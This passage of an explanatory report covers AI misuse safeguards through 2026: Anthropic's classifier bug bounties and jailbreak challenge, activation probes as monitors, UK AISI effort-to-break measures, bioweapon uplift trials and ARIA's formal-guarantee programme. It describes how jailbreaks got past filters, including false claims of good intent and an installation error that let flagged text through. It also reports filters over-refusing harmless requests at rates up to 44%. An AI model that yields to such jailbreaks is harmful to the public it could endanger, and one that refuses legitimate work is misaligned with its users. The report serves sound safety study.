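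The tests concentrated on *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 took an active part over two months. The participants had ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, none of which had answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. No participant got answers as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than six questions, even when all of that participant's reports were combined.

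The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic couldn't have used it in a product. The test didn't penalize refusals of harmless requests, so a filter that refused everything would have done even better.

One report did seem to succeed. Sharma and colleagues traced this to an error in how they had installed the filter, which let some text through after the filter had flagged it. They reasonably didn't count it against the classifiers, but such an error would be as useful to an attacker as a flaw in the classifiers themselves.

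The researchers then built a more practical version and tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks on it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results:

| Measure | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Extra refusals in ordinary conversations | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computing cost | – | 23.7% |

The refusal figure comes from 5,000 real conversations, so it amounts to 19 extra refusals, too few to distinguish from chance. The 86% is high partly because the researchers had discarded prompts that failed on a model trained only to be helpful. It doesn't estimate how often real attackers succeed, but the comparison still shows that the filter stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

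By this point, human attackers had spent thousands of hours on a prototype that was impractical to use, while the practical version had faced only automated tests. Anthropic therefore opened a public challenge on 3 February 2025, with eight levels that each posed a question about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people or teams did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

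This result is broadly consistent with the earlier one. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a success is compatible with a rate as high as one success per 1,000 hours, and the challenge produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. The two systems were different and the hours weren't independent, so this is only a rough comparison.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, although it could normally have updated the filter or investigated users who repeatedly triggered it.

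TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* reported the company's claim that the system could stop almost all jailbreaks. The Decoder (2025) gave figures for refusals and computing use, and later ran a headline about the system being broken within days. Both outlets' coverage was accurate, and TechRadar's story shows that a defence can get favourable coverage outside the research world before anyone has broken it.

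### Is one universal jailbreak the right test?

The programmer Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had asked participants to find a universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. The public challenge gives this objection some support, since all 339 participants Anthropic counted got past the first question.

Sharma and colleagues chose the goal because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong. They illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful participant, who got detailed answers to six questions out of ten. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is

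$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006,$$

or about 0.6%. The researchers warn that this is an illustration and not a precise estimate. It applies to someone who needs help with everything. A trained chemist who is stuck on one step needs only one answer, and for that person Willison's standard is the better one.

### The second generation

Further tests exposed weaknesses in the original design, and in January 2026 Anthropic described a series of replacements. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The figures for the final version come from Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

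| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| One filter reading both sides of the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| The same idea in two stages, to save computing | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Final version, with probes added | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

The probes are similar to the ones that detected sleeper agents. They read the model's activations, use little enough computation to screen all traffic, and pass anything suspicious to a stronger filter. The final version adds about 1% to the computation required and refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or one in 2,000, in a month of use. The extra refusals in the 2025 test were about one in 260.

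The savings in cost and refusals are clearer than the gain in security. Even if the final version were no more secure than the original, there would be a more than 10% chance of a count as low as one in 198,000 attempts. The pattern across all four designs is encouraging, but the testers' questions and rewards changed between designs.

Four attacks on the original design got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and took 27 hours on average to find. Only one attack on the second design did so, and it took 100 hours to find. For the last two designs, the paper reports that no attack in the main tests got all eight answers with detail similar to an unguarded model's. That standard is harder for an attacker to meet, so these zeros aren't strictly comparable with the earlier counts. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that outside experts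 did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

A jailbreak can succeed and still leave the attacker with a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two kinds of attack affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions. It fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. A transcript of a successful jailbreak doesn't show this loss, so it can make the danger look greater than it is. But the researchers are not reassured, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that reduces accuracy less.

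### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by the time an expert needs to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, dated 18 December 2025 in a UK government factsheet (2025), compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. Breaking the first model took 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public, while the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new attack.

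"Forty times harder to break" is a measurable claim, and other testers could repeat the measurement and get a different answer. But a screenshot can't show the difference, because a chatbot answering a question it should have refused looks the same whether the jailbreak took ten minutes or seven hours.

The announcement still got some coverage. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported "huge strides" but also that every system remained vulnerable. Computer Weekly described the increase from minutes to hours as a significant improvement across multiple model generations, which makes it sound like a steady trend. The institute compared two unnamed models and didn't say whether they came from the same company. It also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models while others took experts many hours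 to jailbreak, so part of the 40-fold difference could be between companies rather than over time.

The progress was also limited to certain subjects. Biological misuse is among the best-defended areas, and the institute often found jailbreaks for other kinds of request much more easily. Models that anyone can download remained particularly hard to protect, because users can easily remove the safeguards, as the House members saw in April 2026. More capable models weren't reliably safer either. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute thinks the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it.

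The institute's seven hours is how long skilled testers took to succeed once, while the 3,700 hours of Anthropic's challenge include the time of everyone who tried, whether or not they succeeded. If 100 people each spend ten hours attacking a filter and one of them breaks it, the total is 1,000 hours per success, although the person who broke it needed only ten. A company could make the filter sound a hundred times stronger by reporting the total.

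Both figures measure the effort of finding a jailbreak, which can be much greater than the effort of using one. The first model in the institute's comparison was broken in ten minutes because someone else had already found the jailbreak. If the testers had posted their seven-hour attack online, the next person might have needed only minutes to use it, until the company blocked it. Effort-to-break is therefore most useful when the company also watches for new jailbreaks and responds quickly. Anthropic has prepared to do this. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, it invites reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on social media and public forums.

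The measure doesn't show how much harm a safeguard prevents. The institute warns that a model can comply with a request and still give information that is wrong or that a novice couldn't use. It also expects novices to take far longer than its experts. It argues for stronger safeguards because keeping the best models hard to misuse for a year or two would give governments and companies time to prepare before cheaper models with the same abilities become widely available.

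### A release held back

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented the pause as one of several voluntary steps towards the rules he wanted for the whole industry. The passage that Johnson quotes describes the filters as "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

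Ten months earlier, the same company had reported its filters' best results to date. Both statements can be true, because a filter that lets through one attack in 200,000 may be good enough for one model but too weak for a more capable successor whose answers could do more harm.

Local television stations also carried Eadicicco's CNN story, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), which led with the pause. Johnson's article merged the pause with a separate six-week delay to the training of Anthropic's next model. Amodei gave no example of a jailbreak to explain the pause, so in this case an undramatic judgement about filters reached the general press and delayed a commercial release. But he gave no failure rate either, and outsiders can't tell how far the filters fell short or what result would end the pause.

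## AI help with biological weapons: early warnings and controlled trials, 2023–2026

A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is useful only if the answers would help someone. In June 2023, researchers at MIT reported a classroom exercise suggesting they would. Two controlled studies in January 2024 and a larger one in February 2026 found no significant effect on their main measures. Before the 2026 results came out, leading AI companies had decided they could no longer rule out the danger.

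### An hour in a classroom

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which students without a scientific background and their instructors formed three groups of three or four. (Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots, and dual-use technology can serve good or harmful ends.) The groups spent an hour asking GPT-4, Bard and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The paper is based on what each group then reported learning.

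The chatbots answered most questions freely. When one refused, participants could often get an answer by claiming good intentions or using a jailbreak found online. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents "widely accessible" as soon as scientists had credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. But they wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the process of reliably causing a pandemic.

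The exercise is a valid counterexample to the claim that safety training stopped chatbots from sharing dangerous knowledge. It can't measure how much the chatbots added to what people could already find, because participants could also search the internet on their own devices and no group did the same assignment with only a search engine. Soice and colleagues called their work a "qualitative classroom exercise", not a rigorous experiment, and published it because they found the results worrying enough to act on.

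The paper's influence is easiest to trace in the three later studies, all of which cite it. RAND lists it among the concerns and disagreements behind its study, alongside congressional testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an essay in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng calls fears of catastrophe overhyped.

The MIT class's influence on politicians is harder to establish. Soice and colleagues had recommended that outside experts test new models before release. Less than five months later, President Biden ordered companies to test whether their most advanced AI could help produce biological or nuclear weapons. But Amodei and others were giving similar warnings, so the timing doesn't show that the class influenced the order.

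### Adding the missing group

The later studies measured *uplift*, the extra ability that a tool gives someone, by comparing people who had an AI model and the internet with people who had only the internet. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported RAND's study in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) a week later. The largest of the three studies is a laboratory trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

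| Study | Internet only | Internet and AI | Result with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 4 teams of three | 8 teams of three | Plans scored 0.22 points lower out of 9 | 1.2 lower to 0.8 higher |
| OpenAI, experts | 25 people | 25 people | Accuracy 0.88 points higher out of 10 | Not given in the text |
| OpenAI, students | 25 people | 25 people | Accuracy 0.25 points higher out of 10 | Not given in the text |
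| Hong and colleagues | 76 people | 77 people | 5.2% finished, compared with 6.6% | 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet-only rate |

RAND's report doesn't give an interval, but the one in the table follows from the team scores it prints.

Each RAND team played attackers in one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Eight experts in biology or security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The average score was 3.30 with AI and 3.52 without it, and no team wrote a plan good enough to carry out.

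RAND used two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. One refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to Google. The null result therefore partly reflects that model's safeguards, and doesn't show what the model could have done without them.

Differences between teams also mattered more than access to AI. RAND added a team skilled at jailbreaking, whose plan got the highest score, 5.24. But the team owed this mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature, and its plan did not go through a round of review that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or AI came last and third from last, even though they had access to a model.

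OpenAI's experts all had PhDs and laboratory experience, and those given AI used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students given AI used the ordinary version and spent a good deal of time trying to get around its safeguards. Everyone had up to five hours for five written research tasks.

OpenAI reported that none of the gains was statistically significant, but disclosed in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction for multiple comparisons. It compared the groups on several measures and tasks, and the more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is that one will look significant by chance. The usual correction divides the threshold for significance by the number of comparisons, so with ten comparisons the threshold falls from 5% to 0.5%.

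The correction was reasonable, since choosing the most striking comparison afterwards would have been misleading. But it reduces false alarms by making real effects easier to miss. OpenAI acknowledges that in tests for danger, missing a real effect may be much worse than raising a false alarm.

The 2026 trial tested laboratory work instead of written answers. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters turned off. Staff graded the work without knowing which group it came from.

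The main measure was completing all three core tasks, which four people did with AI and five did without it. Each participant had up to 156 hours, compared with one hour in the MIT exercise.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Hong and colleagues divide the success rate in the AI group by the rate in the internet group to get a *risk ratio*:

$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that the two groups succeeded equally often. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. "No significant difference" means that the interval includes 1, but the result doesn't rule out AI doubling the number of novices able to do this work, which would be alarming.

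The interval is wide because only nine people finished. If three more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.38. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The interval still includes the relative increase the researchers had planned for, about 2.15 times.

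The trial is more conclusive about how often novices succeeded with AI. Four of 77 did, which puts the true rate below about 13% for similar people using the same models. This is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots could not turn most beginners into capable virologists in eight weeks, but very weak evidence that the chatbots gave no help.

Other measures suggest that the AI models gave some help. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis chosen after the trial, which pooled all five tasks, estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval also includes 1, but Hong and colleagues use its upper end to argue that an average effect above 2.6 is unlikely, which is more useful for setting policy than knowing that the result was statistically insignificant.

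Even at the upper end of RAND's interval, AI would have raised the average plan's score from about 3.5 to 4.3, which on RAND's scale still means a plan with several flaws. The study is therefore somewhat reassuring about plans written with the models tested, though it can't rule out a modest benefit.

### Null results with a short life

A larger trial would have narrowed these intervals, but its result would still have applied only to the models tested. Mouton made this point about the RAND study in remarks quoted by the news site DailyAI. He said that the failure of the models available then to close the gap in attackers' knowledge didn't mean later models would also fail. For the same reason, an old null result doesn't show that today's AI is safe.

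The 2026 trial began to go out of date before it ended, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 while participants were still working. The results came out almost six months after the last session. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They re-examined the participants' records to see whether lack of hands-on skill had really been what stopped people.

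One task began with choosing materials from a list, which required no laboratory skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate in the practical part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), about twice the 21% (12 of 56) that the original count implied. The lower figure had made the practical work look like the main obstacle.

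Those 29 people may have been more capable than the rest, so better advice wouldn't necessarily have given everyone a 41% chance. Still, the models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They expect new trials could show more uplift. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn biosecurity professionals against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*.

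Failure demonstrations can go out of date too. The MIT participants used jailbreaks copied from the internet, and companies have since built filters to stop such prompts. But developers keep making models more capable, so a null result about what models can do usually becomes less reliable over time.

### An effect on the screen

In the same month as the laboratory trial, another study did find a large effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on work done at a computer. (This is a different Zhang from the one who counted attack and defence papers.) Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer tasks that involved programming. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only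 the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outperformed experts on some tests.

OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). (RCT stands for randomised controlled trial.) Participants in the laboratory trial could use o3, but almost all of them failed to complete the core tasks. These results don't contradict each other, because someone can answer questions correctly and still fail at laboratory work. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to explain in text.

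Tests on a screen are cheaper and faster to repeat than laboratory trials, but they also become less informative over time. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many existing tasks no longer provide useful information about new models. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which are thought most relevant to real risks.

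### When companies stopped waiting for proof

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model had not needed them, but the company thought that upcoming models increasingly might. The same report describes a policy that requires the stricter safeguards unless the company has determined that a model is far enough below the danger threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company wasn't claiming to know the model was risky, but "we can't rule it out" (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

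Anthropic's evidence included a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Groups of this size are too small to rule out even a fairly large effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited none of the six other companies it assessed with such a trial. OpenAI's much larger study was from early 2024, so the institute presumably counted only tests of newer models.

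OpenAI reached a similar position in June 2025, when it announced new safeguards in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). The company said it expected its upcoming models to reach a "High" level of capability, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. As NTI's *Risky Business* reports, OpenAI later put in that category ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks.

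These decisions didn't depend on a trial that had found a significant effect. In 2024, researchers had asked whether they could show that AI helped, and with small samples they couldn't. In 2025, Anthropic asked whether it could rule out that its model helped enough to matter, which small samples also don't allow. The same inconclusive study would therefore have reassured people in 2024 and triggered stricter safeguards in 2025. For a danger on the scale of a pandemic, the second approach makes more sense, although it can burden harmless users for a risk that turns out to be small.

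Opus 4 was among the models in the 2026 laboratory trial, so the trial partly tested whether Anthropic's caution was warranted. The low success rate suggests Anthropic may have acted earlier than it had to. But the company decided nine months before the results came out, and a possible 2.6-fold increase in success doesn't show that the safeguards were unnecessary.

By 2026, Anthropic was making stronger claims. In trials reported that April, participants using Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in a written protocol, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. No participant produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial, graders judged no plan both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed, according to a summary titled *RSP Evaluations*.

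In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company already treated the model as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that Mythos 5 did not cross a higher threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

Outside reviewers reached the same conclusion about the next version in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1...* (CB stands for chemical and biological), but criticised the evidence. The finding depended heavily on the judgement of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three had given feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had let outsiders examine the model for other risks but had disclosed no outside check of this part of its assessment, so the public largely has to take this assurance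 on trust.

### How the findings spread

OpenAI's warning in June 2025 spread quickly. Axios covered it the same day in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), followed by Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development* and Jackson (2025) in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*. The headlines were accurate, but they reported a forecast about models OpenAI hadn't released, and the forecast could attract this coverage without a trial behind it.

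The null results also got attention, and were sometimes stated more strongly than the evidence allowed. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes RAND as concluding that chatbots "do not increase the risk" of biological attacks by terrorists or other non-state groups. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement, since the study had tested only planning. The study's failure to find a significant difference also does not show that there was none. The report itself drew a narrower conclusion, limited to existing models, and recommended that researchers monitor new ones.

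A forum post about OpenAI's study was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, while the news site DailyAI ran the headline *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024). The forum title was wrong, because the study found a small improvement that could have been due to chance and didn't test whether an attack would work. DailyAI's headline was more alarming but closer to OpenAI's own reading that GPT-4 might help experts find information.

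It is unclear how much opponents of AI regulation used the null results, though RAND's flat wording would have suited them. Some of the clearest efforts to spread the results came from people who took the danger seriously. The person who posted *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of...* on the Effective Altruism Forum had previously shared claims about the risk, and thought it important to "boost this negative result". After the 2026 trial, another post on the forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, accepted the null result but argued that help for experts matters more and would come first.

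The 2026 null result may have influenced specialists more than the positive computer-based study from the same month. It led to a reanalysis, probably because the trial was the largest of its kind and the result was surprising. Forecasters in a companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results, but they saw one another's forecasts at the same time, so the trial may not explain all of the change.

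Public attention in 2026 stayed mostly on the danger. Jia and colleagues write that press coverage of AI and biological misuse revived the debate over how much AI can help. In September, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, used these cases to point out gaps in American rules on AI and risky research. Concern at RAND had also continued after its null result. Later in 2024, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (2024), published in *Nature* by two RAND researchers and their co-authors, urged governments to decide faster which risks matter most and how to test for them.

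## Public and charitable money for guarantees, 2024–2026

In 2025, AI companies tightened their safeguards because small trials couldn't rule out that their models would help people make biological weapons. Some researchers want to rely less on trials and more on mathematical proof. In the earlier cases, guarantees had little reach outside research, but these researchers attracted a lot of money even though nobody had built an advanced AI system with the kind of guarantee they wanted. In 2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, started a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI.

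### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (May 2024). The paper's 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Christian Szegedy, who led the 2013 work on adversarial examples. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. They want a similar change in AI because tests can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

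A guaranteed safe system has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks the AI against the specification and produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

One proposed use is a machine that makes DNA to order. Its world model would describe how a DNA sequence relates to disease, and its specification would set a limit on risk. The verifier would have to show that each sequence was below that limit before the machine made it. The AI that designed the sequence could remain a black box, because the verifier would check only the sequence.

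Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to one derived rigorously from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of what people might want. Verifiers are scored from 0 to 10, and automated red-teaming scores 4. Only the top three levels provide strong guarantees. At level 8 the tester knows how much remains untested, level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the chance of failure, and at level 10 people can also read and check the proof.

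Even a level 10 proof is only as good as the world model. Suppose the model has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, and someone has proved within the model that a system is safe for $n$ steps. The probability that it is safe in reality is then at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If the model is wrong up to one time in 1,000, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees safety with a probability of only 37%. The real probability could be much higher, because many errors in a model are harmless. But guaranteeing 99% over 10,000 steps requires an error rate of about one in a million. By the rule of three, confirming that rate through testing would take about three million steps without an error. Proof doesn't remove the need for evidence about the world, though a model based on well-established physics may need much less new testing.

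### Objections and replies

The world may be too complicated to model well enough, especially where people are involved. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. It can also allow for a range of human behaviour without predicting which will occur. The verifier then has to prove safety across the whole range, which makes the proof more trustworthy but harder to get. For example, a self-driving car that had to be safe whatever other drivers did might not be able to drive at all.

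Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the AI's model might be accurate but not human-readable. They themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both. An AI following one plan also has less to predict than a verifier that must rule out every harmful outcome. Their better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and writing them down lets other people challenge them.

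The specification may be even harder to get right. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person receiving it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure that usually correlates with harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches also need a formal definition of the AI's goal, and that AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two drafts disagree. That is true, but a developer who trains a model on examples of good answers doesn't claim to have proved it safe. A gap in the definition matters more for a proof, because people may rely on the proof in the cases the definition leaves out.

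The proposal is more convincing for narrow properties, such as that nobody can log into a machine without the right credentials. Even then, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware, much as rounding errors undermined some certificates for image classifiers.

The other big objection is that proving even fairly simple properties of software has required a lot of work by specialists. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of this work. They also argue that developers could reuse specifications and proof methods for new systems but would have to repeat thorough testing for each one.

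### ARIA changes course

ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. ARIA hoped for guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. It has since changed all three parts of the programme.

| Part | Original plan | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Languages and software for models, specifications and proofs | Larger, with £18 million from the cancelled part |
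| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit organisation | Cancelled |
| Applications | Guaranteed AI for uses such as energy networks and clinical trials | Mainly cybersecurity, with a £20 million call |

Work on the tools began with theory. Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI* advertised 10 to 16 awards and up to £3.5 million for the first year. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, many in abstract areas of mathematics such as category theory. Together, the projects are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for writing models, specifications and proofs. By September 2026, at least seven had closed.

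Nine teams working on applications were to develop ways to provide quantitative guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the supply process. This is useful preparation, but ARIA has not announced an AI system with such guarantees in everyday use.

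ARIA dropped the machine-learning award first. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that leading AI models had improved faster than expected. Dalrymple now expected ordinary models to soon acquire the abilities that the winning team would have worked on. Dalrymple had told colleagues that the programme would probably select none of the applicants, and ARIA's technology chief suggested stopping immediately.

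ARIA later dropped the second phase of the original applications as well. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

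After these decisions, ARIA still spends heavily on proof, but much of the new work is about ordinary software that attackers might target. Counting the whole £59 million as money for guarantees about AI behaviour would therefore overstate how much funding that idea has attracted.

### What the cybersecurity teams must prove

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals published in May, offered three to six teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to use AI to build important software components and prove key security properties of them. ARIA has since funded eight projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android phones, and has opened a rolling call for more.

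The work runs in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, then an independent red team attacks it for a week. In the last week, the builders study the attacks and choose their next target. ARIA set aside £2 million to £3 million for the red team because a specification may be incomplete, a list of threats may miss a real attack, and assumptions about the surrounding system may fail.

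The proofs also don't cover attacks that don't depend on flaws in code, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password. ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from the kind it hopes to eliminate. That is still a lot of damage, and engineers can write down definitions of many software failures, unlike "harmful advice".

This kind of proof had already worked in HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. HACMS used formally verified software in real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and the verified parts withstood sustained red-team attacks. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, later became ARIA's chief executive. The change of direction therefore brought Safeguarded AI closer to work that funders could cite as a success.

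### Can AI make proofs affordable?

Verifying software used to take a great deal of labor. ARIA estimates that verifying seL4, a small operating-system core of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. CompCert, a verified program that translates code into a form computers can run, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

AI can help because finding a proof is usually much harder than checking it. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a small program can check each step of a proof even if nobody trusts the AI that found it. Dalrymple and colleagues say such a checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code.

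AI systems have become very good at searching for proofs. Hubert and colleagues' *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a system that solves problems at the level of international mathematics competitions, with its proofs verified by Lean, a widely used proof checker. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model from April 2025, also writes proofs in Lean and was trained to break a hard theorem into smaller goals. By autumn 2026, AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs of much harder theorems.

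For software, ARIA cites a benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues with 12,504 specifications in three programming languages. Given only the specification, existing language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. The benchmark dates from 2025, so current models may well do better. But its tasks came with specifications, and someone who wants to verify an existing product often has to write the specification first.

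None of these results gives a cost per line to compare with seL4. Judging by ARIA's budget, computing may replace some of the spending on wages without making proof cheap. ARIA expects each team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing per cycle. A team that spent the full amount in all eight cycles would use £1.6 million, nearly half of the largest grant. If the money pays for proofs of much bigger systems than seL4, the cost per line will still have fallen a great deal.

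Easier proof search also doesn't help with a bad world model or specification. Mathematicians usually agree on the statement of a conjecture before anyone proves it, but there is no agreed formal definition of a safe chatbot. Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proving, and part of the programme is meant to help people check them.

### Proofs about the AI itself

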